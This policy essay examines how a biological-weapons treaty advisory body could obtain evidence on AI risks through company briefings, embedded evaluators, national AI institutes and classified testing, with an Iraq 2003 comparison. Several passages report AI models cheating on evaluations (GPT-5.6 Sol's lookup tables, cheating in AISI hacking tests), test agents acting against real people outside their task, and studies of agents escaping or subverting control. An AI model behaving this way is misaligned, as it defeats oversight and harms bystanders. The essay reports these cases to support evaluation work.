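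Trade secrets are the easiest case. A company mainly wants to keep them from competitors, so it can show them to a reader who doesn't work for a competitor and who leaves without the files. But the reader may not be able to repeat much of what they saw. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could "accelerate other AI developers".

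Hazardous information is harder to share, because every additional reader, however discreet, adds some risk. But most of what an advisory body needs is not hazardous. It could judge a trial fairly well from the number of participants, their training, the scoring method and the results. The developer could show the questions about pathogens and the model's answers only to one or two specialists with clearance.

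Security concerns often fade with time. A developer has good reason to hide a gap in its filters before closing it, but much less afterwards, as the SecureBio case shows. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI wanted outside assessors to follow included time to fix problems before publication. A body that reports once a year could accept a delay of weeks with almost no effect on its work.

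A private meeting doesn't remove legal exposure, however. A company that hands over a candid document loses control of it, and the document could turn up later in a lawsuit. Export controls may also apply. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if that person takes nothing away. The government has already intervened in access to leading models. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after an export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. An American developer would probably want its government's agreement before briefing a committee of up to 25 experts, most of them foreign.

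The remaining consideration is reputation, which private disclosure protects only if the audience keeps quiet about what it learns. That silence would defeat the purpose of an advisory body. Developers do sometimes publish embarrassing facts. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months, covering 133 million exchanges with contractors, and downgraded its February verdict. This is evidence that Anthropic will publish some bad news about biology, but not that it publishes all of it.

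### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers used to do most of the reporting on outside tests of their models. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI said that government institutes and independent laboratories had tested early versions of o3. It said it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant" (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). The agreements of autumn 2026 gave outsiders more control over what the public hears.

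Anthropic went furthest, announcing on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace and could use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto over METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). METR can tell readers that Anthropic made redactions and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

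This arrangement proved useful within three weeks. METR had read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, including its section on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, but its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it added there that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

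The public statement was true but gave readers little idea of how close the number was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A BWC body reading that a model had "not reached" CB-2 would be in the same position as the public in August. It should at least ask how far below the threshold the developer thinks the model is.

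On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave or what happens inside them. Transluce published its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) says that its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will spend six weeks on site from early December, reviewing tests for behaviour such as deception. They can ask OpenAI for more access, and Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment for the work.

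Apollo Research wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

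| Arrangement | Scope, and who sets it | Limits on publication | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Employee-like access; the first assessment covered AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research | Anthropic may require redactions but has no veto | Not in the first assessment |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, within agreed rules of access | OpenAI may request redactions; staff conversations need attestation | No |
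| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run; METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI may redact and request delays | No |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; OpenAI rules on further access | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | No |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Goodfire will publish findings as the work proceeds | No |
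| OpenAI and SecureBio | Biological capability and safeguards before release; SecureBio chooses the methods | SecureBio published after the release | Yes |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements as a start but argues that they fall short of this pledge. Many AI safety researchers share this criticism, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

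The larger problem for a BWC body, shown in the last column, is that the outsiders with the deepest access to internal records are studying whether models obey their developers, rather than biological risks. SecureBio had the right models and the right subject, but it tested a product before launch and did not search OpenAI's files for biological tests the company had run but not reported. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, but gives them less access and narrower publication rights than it gives METR. An agreement that combined METR's access with SecureBio's subject would let an evaluator answer many of the questions an advisory body could not.

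METR has also shown that competing developers will give confidential information to the same outsider. In a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, it collected information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about the risk that AI agents inside those companies might escape control. METR wrote private reports first and then a public one that the companies cleared. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The companies did not have to show one another their secrets. Having to do so was the difficulty with including a Google DeepMind employee in the OPCW group.

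### The cryptographers' panel

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic showed several cryptographers a set of unpublished results two weeks before releasing them. One of its models had found the results, which concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind the encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. If the results broke those standards, publishing them carelessly could do great damage.

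Those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported the group's formation on 29 November, amid online rumours that AI had broken encryption. The next day the group released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group found that the new attack would need vastly more computation against the current US standards than the best known attacks. It expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to keep adopting the new standards.

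This is close to what states want from a BWC advisory body. Within two weeks, the experts, whom no government had nominated, looked at a new result, separated its theoretical importance from the practical threat and told people what to do.

But the cryptographers had an advantage that biologists would lack, because a competent reader can check a mathematical proof without trusting the company or using its model. An expert can find flaws in the account of a biological experiment, but needs the model or the raw results to find out whether the account is accurate. The cryptographers also worked towards a publication date after which anyone could correct them, whereas a developer might never release the details of a dangerous biological result.

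Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wrote on 3 December that the rumours had emerged over the previous ten days, which means they began after Anthropic's private briefing. The timing doesn't prove that someone at the briefing talked. Whatever the source, a similar rumour about biological weapons would be harder to dispel, because the advisers might be unable to publish the evidence against it.

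CIRG urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. This request would suit biology very well, where the equivalent is a list of every test a developer ran, including the ones the model failed. The titles and results alone would help, and most of them would be neither hazardous nor commercially valuable.

### Briefing a body that rival states nominate

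A developer could gain a good deal from briefing the BWC's advisers. States will form views about AI and biological weapons anyway, and a company that takes part can correct mistakes before they reach a report. It might also learn about weaknesses, as OpenAI did from SecureBio. A favourable judgement from a committee that included Chinese and Russian experts would carry weight in places where a report by an American non-profit would not.

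Developers can also see how people use their models, which gives them evidence that nobody else can supply. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026). That wording is not a claim that the scientists tried to make a weapon, but this is the kind of case the advisers would want to examine.

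This is also the kind of case a company would least want to present in Geneva. If the scientists worked for a government, the company would in effect be accusing a member state in front of that state's own nominee. It would also have to reveal something about how it detects misuse, which would especially interest people trying to avoid detection.

The BWC draft lacks most of the terms that made the private agreements possible. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who enter its offices and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Under the draft, governments choose the experts and companies have no say, so a developer could not reject a nominee from a state it distrusted. The draft's confidentiality rules are also weak, so the developer could do little if that person passed on what they heard. I expect a sensible company would give such a committee a careful talk based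 mainly on published material.

The body could get more from that talk by adopting some of the evaluators' terms. Like Apollo, it could ask the company to attest in writing to any staff statement the experts wanted to cite. Like METR, it could insist on telling readers when a conclusion depends on withheld material. Neither term requires the company to reveal anything more, so the body would learn something from a refusal.

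An intermediary that developers already trust is the more promising route to deeper access. A BWC working group could send its questions to SecureBio or a similar organisation, which would examine the confidential material and return its conclusions. An institute working for the group might also be able to apply for a less restricted model itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for Mythos, which is the same model as Fable without Fable's strong biological safeguards. It is unclear whether Anthropic would count a weapons-risk assessment as beneficial research. Some states would also object to relying on American organisations that American companies had selected.

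That objection has some merit, because the access programmes described here all involve American developers. No Chinese company took part in METR's pilot, and the STREAM comparison did not include a Chinese model report. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, release the weights of many of their models, but the weights do not come with the developer's unpublished evaluations or records of misuse. The advisers could end up with independent test results for the Chinese models and company briefings for the American ones, and China's nominee would have good reason to complain if the report treated the two kinds of evidence as equivalent.

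## National AI institutes and regulators as a source

Developers already show two governments much of what the BWC's advisers would want to see. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart test leading closed models by agreement with the developers, often before release. The European Union has gone further and given itself the legal power to test models. Any of the three could tell an advisory body things that a company briefing would leave out, but they hold the material on terms that restrict who else may see it.

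### What the British and American institutes receive

The UK government founded AISI in 2023. AISI cannot compel companies to give it access, so it relies on voluntary partnerships. It has announced research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and has described voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. The Microsoft agreement, from May 2026, covers tests of safeguards and high-risk capabilities.

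The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, and "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes the government's access unusually clearly. Developers let the centre test models before release and frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other departments can take part, and the tests can run in classified facilities. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

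The US centre therefore had far better access than the OPCW's advisers, who only heard a talk. It also knew about models that an outside committee would not have known to ask about.

These terms can change when a new government takes office. The Trump administration has renegotiated the centre's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement in September with a non-profit that had sued for them.

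The centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Even if the centre were willing to help, it would have little staff time to spare for a treaty body in Geneva.

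### What they tell other people

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Congress started asking why in August. In November the centre was still not publishing, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the ABC News story worry that findings could be softened to suit the industry. Others expect closeness to the president to bring the centre influence and money. Neither outcome would do much to help an advisory body whose members include Russia and Iran get access to the centre's findings.

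Partners still publish some of the centre's work. AISI and the centre jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The assessment, which AISI published in July 2026, found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of whether models help with chemistry that has both legitimate and harmful uses. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes it as the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale signed with the centre in February 2025.

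AISI publishes much more, though less about biology than about hacking. Its 2026 posts include separate evaluations of how well named models, such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, can hack. As of late October, it had listed no comparable post on how much a named model would help a beginner work with a dangerous pathogen. Its chemical and biological team studies such questions and shares its findings "directly with leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments", according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). Those recipients do not include a committee open to nominees from nearly every country.

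The public gets summaries, such as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, which pools results from two years of tests. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent on the institute's biology questions and 48 per cent on its chemistry questions, and AISI found that the best models had far surpassed the biology score. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that people without training were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with a model's help as with the internet alone.

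That comparison is much closer to the advisers' main question than a test of knowledge is, although writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out. The report also describes AISI's internal studies of laboratory work, which found that novices can succeed at hard tasks when they have access to a model. An adviser would need to know which tasks the studies used, how many novices took part and how a control group did. Without these details, a committee could not weigh the finding against a study with the opposite result.

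### Can AI rebuild a biological tool its owner keeps private?

On 26 October 2026, AISI and SecureBio published a biological study in enough detail for readers to judge it. Some developers of biological design tools keep the code and weights private, either to sell the tool or to prevent misuse. The study, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), tested whether an AI coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself, could rebuild such a tool from its published description.

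The study tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T on the same task. Each agent worked in a sealed computer without internet access and had 12 hours on one modest graphics processor. It received the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the scientific paper. Each model made three attempts with each of three tools at both levels of information, for a total of 72 scored attempts.

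A separate machine held the test data and scored the finished tools. The measure, "reproduction fidelity", was the rebuilt tool's score as a percentage of the original's score on the same test.

| Tool | What the score measures | Average with the full paper, by agent | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed molecular design tool | Whether the generated molecules are chemically valid | 99.2% to 100.7% | An easy test, with almost no room to improve |
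| ProteinMPNN, which designs a protein sequence to fit a given shape | How much of the natural sequence it recovers | 76.7% to 109.5% | The agents may remember its public code |
| RFdiffusion3, limited to generating protein shapes from scratch | How many shapes pass a computer check that a real sequence could fold into them | 0% to 22.8%, apart from GPT-5.6 Sol's 99.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol copied known structures |

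The agents did well on the two simpler tools at a low average cost of about $13 per attempt for the closed tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN. On ProteinMPNN, the best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored higher than the original developers' training code, which reached 89 per cent under the same limits. The agents often needed only the paper's abstract to do well. Having the full paper raised the average score on ProteinMPNN from 84.5 to 92.2 per cent but made almost no difference for the closed tool.

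The models failed on RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol got a near-perfect score by using a lookup table, and between 86 and 98 per cent of its protein shapes were almost identical to entries in a public database. Two of Claude Opus 5's attempts reached about 60 per cent, but nearly all of their shapes lacked beta sheets, a basic structural element that almost all of the original's shapes contained. The original training code scored zero in 12 hours, so the time limit may explain some of the failures.

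The other complication is that models train on public text and code, so an agent may have recalled ProteinMPNN's code rather than rebuilt it. An automated check found clear or suggestive signs of recall in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, but in only three of the 24 on the closed tool. The closed tool therefore provides the best evidence on the question that matters for policy, whether keeping code private keeps a capability private. However, its test is the weakest, because a molecule can be chemically valid and do nothing useful. Muthupandiyan and colleagues claim only that agents reproduced selected functions.

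They also withheld the closed tool's name, citing commercial sensitivity, and its publication date, which might have identified it. An advisory body could do without the name for most purposes, but outsiders need it to repeat the experiment, find out how widely people had discussed the tool online, or judge whether anyone could do harm with it. A temporary working group could reasonably ask AISI for only that last judgement, since sharing it would not reveal whose tool it was.

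Limited access left another gap in the study. The researchers tried Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, but it refused the task. SecureBio had versions of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards for its later run. But given GPT-5.6 Sol's lookup tables, what the Astra agents built should be checked before any score above 100 per cent is taken at face value.

AISI published a second biological study on the same day. It examined leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data, a precaution like the one the Arc Institute took with Evo 2. AISI found that this worked well in open-weight protein models but that further training could undo it. Both studies concern tools that anyone can download or read about, so AISI has few company secrets to protect. An advisory body should expect AISI to be most forthcoming about such tools, and much less so about what a closed general-purpose model can help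 a beginner do.

### Legal powers in Europe, promises in America

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, it can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to test it. It can fine a developer that refuses.

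The Commission also receives reports without opening an investigation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories promise to send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report when they release one of the most capable models. The report describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must cover biological weapons, among other risks. Of the documents available, it is probably the closest to what the BWC's advisers would want, but the public sees at most a summary.

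Article 78 of the AI Act restricts who else can read a Model Report. The Commission, and anyone else who helps to apply the Act, must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may exchange such information with regulators outside the EU whose countries have signed arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. The BWC's advisory body would be neither a regulator nor part of any government, so on a plain reading, the Commission could not give it a Model Report without the developer's consent. The article does not prevent public warnings, so the Commission could perhaps announce that a type of model had become dangerous, without releasing the evidence.

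The developer is free to share its own report, however. An advisory body could ask each company for a copy of what it had already sent to the regulator in Brussels, with the secrets redacted. This would take the company little work. The company would also find it harder to slant the contents for the advisory body, because a regulator with the power to fine it would have the original. A refusal would show only that the company did not want the advisory body to read the report, and the body could record that.

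The United States has so far relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls on risks that include biosecurity, and for an independent outside auditor to assess whether they work. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding.

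Most of the leading American developers will soon have audit reports on their biological safeguards, if they keep their word. The advisers could ask for these too, but only from the companies. The US centre would be a poor source of company files, because federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation.

### Asking an institute to run the questions

An advisory body could avoid many of these problems by using proxy testing instead of asking for the model or the files. The advisers would write the questions, and an institute would put them to a model it already has permission to test and send back the results. The developer would probably have to agree, since it gave access for the government's purposes and not for a treaty body's, but it would not have to trust anyone new with the model.

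In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to share access to models and test them jointly. Later that year they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release. The DualChem benchmark is closer to what the BWC would need. Government specialists advised on the test's scope and question categories, and Sehwag and colleagues at Scale AI ran the evaluation and published it. The benchmark appeared 20 months after the agreement, which would be far too slow for an annual report on AI.

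The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the national institutes. In July 2025 AISI described the closest thing to a multilateral trial, a joint exercise in which members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods and did not cover biology. When the members met again in Seoul in July 2026, they were still working out best practice, so the advisers could not simply order a biological test from the network.

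When the advisers ask for a score, they should also ask for a sample of the model's output, or a statement from someone who has read the output, because a score alone can badly mislead. In the RFdiffusion3 result, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to have matched the most complex tool in the study, but the researchers examined the protein shapes and found that it had not. Such problems are common. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability.

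The test set-up matters as much as the questions. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues changed the software through which the agents ran commands, Kimi K3's score on ProteinMPNN with the full paper fell from 71.9 per cent to zero, probably because the model could not operate the new software properly. The scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed. AISI has also found that agents do better with more computing power. An advisory body that left these choices to the institute could receive a reassuring result that was due to limited computing power or unsuitable software.

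Proxy testing also carries some risk for the tester. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people outside the task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of internet access and added live monitoring, and that it could resume most of its work by 1 October. The incident did not involve biology, but an advisory body would want to know what safety rules covered a test done in its name.

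American export controls could also restrict access. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 led Anthropic to disable both for all its customers. Under a similar order, even a British institute might need US government permission to test a model on behalf of a committee that included Chinese and Russian experts.

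### Hiding the model and the questions from each other

In proxy testing, the institute sees the questions, and the developer may see them too if the model runs on the developer's servers. The advisers may sometimes want to keep the questions secret, because a developer that has seen them can train its next model to do well on them or to refuse them, and because the questions themselves may be hazardous.

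A secure enclave, a protected area inside a chip that even the machine's owner cannot read, could let advisers test a model without either side seeing the other's material. The developer encrypts its model and the advisers encrypt their questions. The chip then issues a signed message showing exactly which program it is running. Each side checks that this is the program they agreed on, then releases its key. The program decrypts the model and questions inside the enclave, runs the test and outputs only the results both sides have agreed to release.

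OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has piloted this method with AISI and Anthropic. The pilot used a small public model in place of the secret one and harmless biology questions in place of the sensitive ones. It is decent evidence that the procedure can work, but little evidence that a developer would load its most valuable model into an enclave at the request of a committee it did not choose.

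The method also makes cheating harder to catch. ReproBAIT kept the test data away from the agents, much as an enclave would, but its researchers could look at both the agents' work and the test data. An enclave that released only a score would have reported GPT-5.6 Sol's lookup tables as a success. The two sides could agree to release samples of the output, but each sample reveals a little more about the model or the questions. The signed message also doesn't prove that the model in the enclave is the one customers use, unless the developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the released version.

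The BWC could use this hardware later. For now, a committee that meets so rarely would learn more by sending an institute twenty good questions than by putting the same effort into the hardware.

### Whose institute?

Few of the treaty's members have an institute that could do this work. Nine countries and the EU founded the international network of these institutes in 2024. Kenya was the only African member, and neither China nor Russia joined. If the advisory body relied on these institutes, a few mostly Western governments would supply its evidence about closed models, and the other members would have to accept that evidence or do without it.

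Some delegations would have reason to doubt the independence of national institutes. The US centre reports informally to the White House of a president who wants American companies to lead in AI. Britain's AISI is in a better position, because it publishes its methods and has reported embarrassing facts about itself. But the British government also has commercial ties to the industry. In October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab backed by up to £300 million of government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab is meant to strengthen Britain's defences against biological threats, and nothing suggests that the money has influenced AISI's findings, but a sceptical delegation would still raise it. Since the advisory body works by consensus, one sceptic might be enough to keep a finding out of its main conclusions.

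Having a friendly government confirm AISI's findings would not help much. AISI's recent partnerships are with Germany and Australia, whose agreement is unlikely to persuade Russia or Iran.

Open-weight models allow a better check. An institute that ran the advisers' questions on a closed model could run them in the same way on an open one and publish all but the hazardous parts of the open-model test. Any state with a competent laboratory could then repeat that test. ReproBAIT would suit this well because two of its four models are Chinese and ProteinMPNN is public. A university in Beijing or Brasília could repeat that part of the study from the published description for about $20 an attempt. If its results for Kimi K3 matched AISI's, its government would have some reason to believe AISI's figures for Claude Opus 5. An institute could still report honestly on the open model and dishonestly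 on the closed one, but it would have to falsify results deliberately, which is much more serious than choosing a convenient method.

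## States' classified assessments: Iraq in 2003 and AI in 2026

Intelligence services and defence laboratories publish much less than the national AI institutes. A state could pass some of what its services and laboratories know to the BWC's advisers, who would have to decide how much to trust it. UN inspectors in Iraq faced the same decision in the months before the invasion of March 2003, and official inquiries have since published much of the record.

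### The mobile laboratories

In November 2002 the UN Security Council sent inspectors back to Iraq and asked every state to tell them what it knew about banned weapons there. UNMOVIC, a UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, covered biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered nuclear weapons.

The American case on biological weapons relied heavily on one informant. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball had sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed on their reports, but American intelligence officers did not get to question him until 2004. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated the reports in Washington without trying to validate them.

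In the late 1990s, US agencies judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002, they judged that it did have them, and that its programme was larger than before the 1991 Gulf War. They changed their assessment in large part because of the supposed mobile laboratories. Warning signs about Curveball had emerged well before they finished the October 2002 assessment.

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, showed the Security Council drawings of the laboratories. Nobody in the audience could have known how little evidence supported them, and even senior American officials had reason to think there was more. In an internal note of December 2002, an aide to the CIA's deputy director mentioned "confirmation/replication" of Curveball's design by American contractors and added "(it works)", according to an article published by the Federation of American Scientists.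 The deputy director later described the contractors' work more cautiously as an independent assessment of the processes.

The arms control expert Milton Leitenberg investigated and concluded that nobody had built a mock-up or produced any agent, as the Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported. Apparently only the drawings existed. After the war, an American-led search found no mobile biological weapons facilities.

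The note matters for an advisory body because its readers could misunderstand it even though they had security clearance. "Replication" might mean that engineers had built and run the equipment, or that somebody had looked at a sketch and thought it plausible. A secret document can have as little evidence behind it as a public one, and fewer people can notice when it does.

### What the inspectors found

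The inspectors could at least visit the sites named in the intelligence. By January 2003 they had visited 13 sites that US and British intelligence had named as major "facilities of concern" and had reported no signs of revived weapons work, according to Associated Press' *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'*. Britain also gave them leads on 19 sites, drawn from about 30 pieces of intelligence. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the war, UNMOVIC visited seven of the 19, examined part of another and scanned one more with ground-penetrating radar, leaving ten uninspected.

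On 14 February Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had found no banned weapons, apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions that Iraq should have declared and destroyed. Some of the intelligence had been useful. One tip led inspectors to a private home containing documents, mainly about enriching uranium with lasers. Other tips led to sites with nothing banned on them.

Blix also challenged Powell's argument, in his presentation, that Iraq was cleaning up sites before inspections. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix said the evidence could be interpreted differently. The satellite images of one munitions depot were taken several weeks apart and might have shown routine work. UNMOVIC could say this with some authority because its staff knew the depot.

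The mobile laboratories were harder to check because finding nothing at a site did little to rule out laboratories that could be moved. Inspectors looked at declared and undeclared sites, and on 7 March Blix reported that they had so far found no evidence of banned activity. He wanted Iraq to help develop random checks on road traffic.

By the time the inspectors left on 18 March, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA 237 at 148, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. UNMOVIC conceded that this work had not shortened the list of unresolved questions. UNMOVIC's findings were good evidence against many specific claims but did not prove that Iraq had no weapons, and the United States and its allies invaded anyway. Two years later, a presidential commission found that US intelligence had been "dead wrong in almost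 all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons, the Arms Control Association reported.

### The Niger documents

The IAEA had an easier job with a set of papers that appeared to show Niger had agreed to sell Iraq several tons of uranium. Britain had claimed publicly in September 2002 that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, and President George W. Bush had repeated the claim in January 2003, but the IAEA did not get the papers until February.

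IAEA staff compared the papers' format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, according to the American broadcaster VOA. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director, told the Security Council that the papers were not authentic. CNN (2003) reported that one letter carried a "childlike" imitation of the president's signature, and that another, dated October 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office 14 years earlier.

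The CIA's internal memo of 11 March, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), did not dispute the IAEA's conclusion. It added that the United States had expressed concern about the papers' veracity when it gave them to the inspectors. That caution counts in the Americans' favour, though they shared it privately and after the president's public claim.

The IAEA could judge only the documents it had received. It showed that they were forged, but it could not determine whether Iraq had ever sought uranium in Africa. Britain maintained that its own claim rested on separate intelligence, and a British review accepted this in 2004.

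### What the advisers would lack

Blix told the Security Council that inspectors must base their reports on evidence they can examine themselves and present in public. UNMOVIC could follow that rule because it had helicopters, laboratories and the right to enter buildings without notice. A BWC advisory body would have none of these. If a state told it that a closed model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, the body would have to run the model and read the raw evaluation results to check the claim, much as inspectors visited sites and checked signatures, but the company or the state could refuse to allow either.

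Under Blix's rule, the advisers would therefore have to leave out nearly everything that a state told them in confidence. If they relaxed the rule, they would be in the same position as the diplomats who watched Powell's presentation, except that they would have no inspectors to send to check the claims.

### Classified tests of AI models

Classified testing of AI dates back to at least April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The Indian news site Firstpost noted that the company had disclosed no findings.

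After about a year, NNSA and Anthropic had a result they could discuss publicly. NNSA had written a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power or medicine, at a classification level Anthropic's staff were allowed to read. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts generated from NNSA's examples, so that neither NNSA's secrets nor customers' conversations had to be shared. In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, but in real use it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East.

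Those figures describe the filter, not how much the model knew about nuclear weapons, which NNSA had spent the year testing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the safeguard "security theater", arguing that a model that had never seen nuclear secrets in training would not need it. NNSA went on to help build the filter, which suggests that its testers saw something to worry about, but the agency may only have been careful. The test results, which are secret, would probably settle the argument.

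Much less is public about biology. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 ordered the government to develop a capability for testing nuclear risks, including through classified tests, but for biological and chemical threats it asked for a plan for future classified evaluations. The US centre's May 2026 agreements permit classified testing, and Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the tests would be run in classified environments. NIST said that evaluators regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from across the government. Energy Department laboratories joined the taskforce when it was founded in 2024, so the government has biologists it could use. The government has not announced the result of any classified biological test of a named model.

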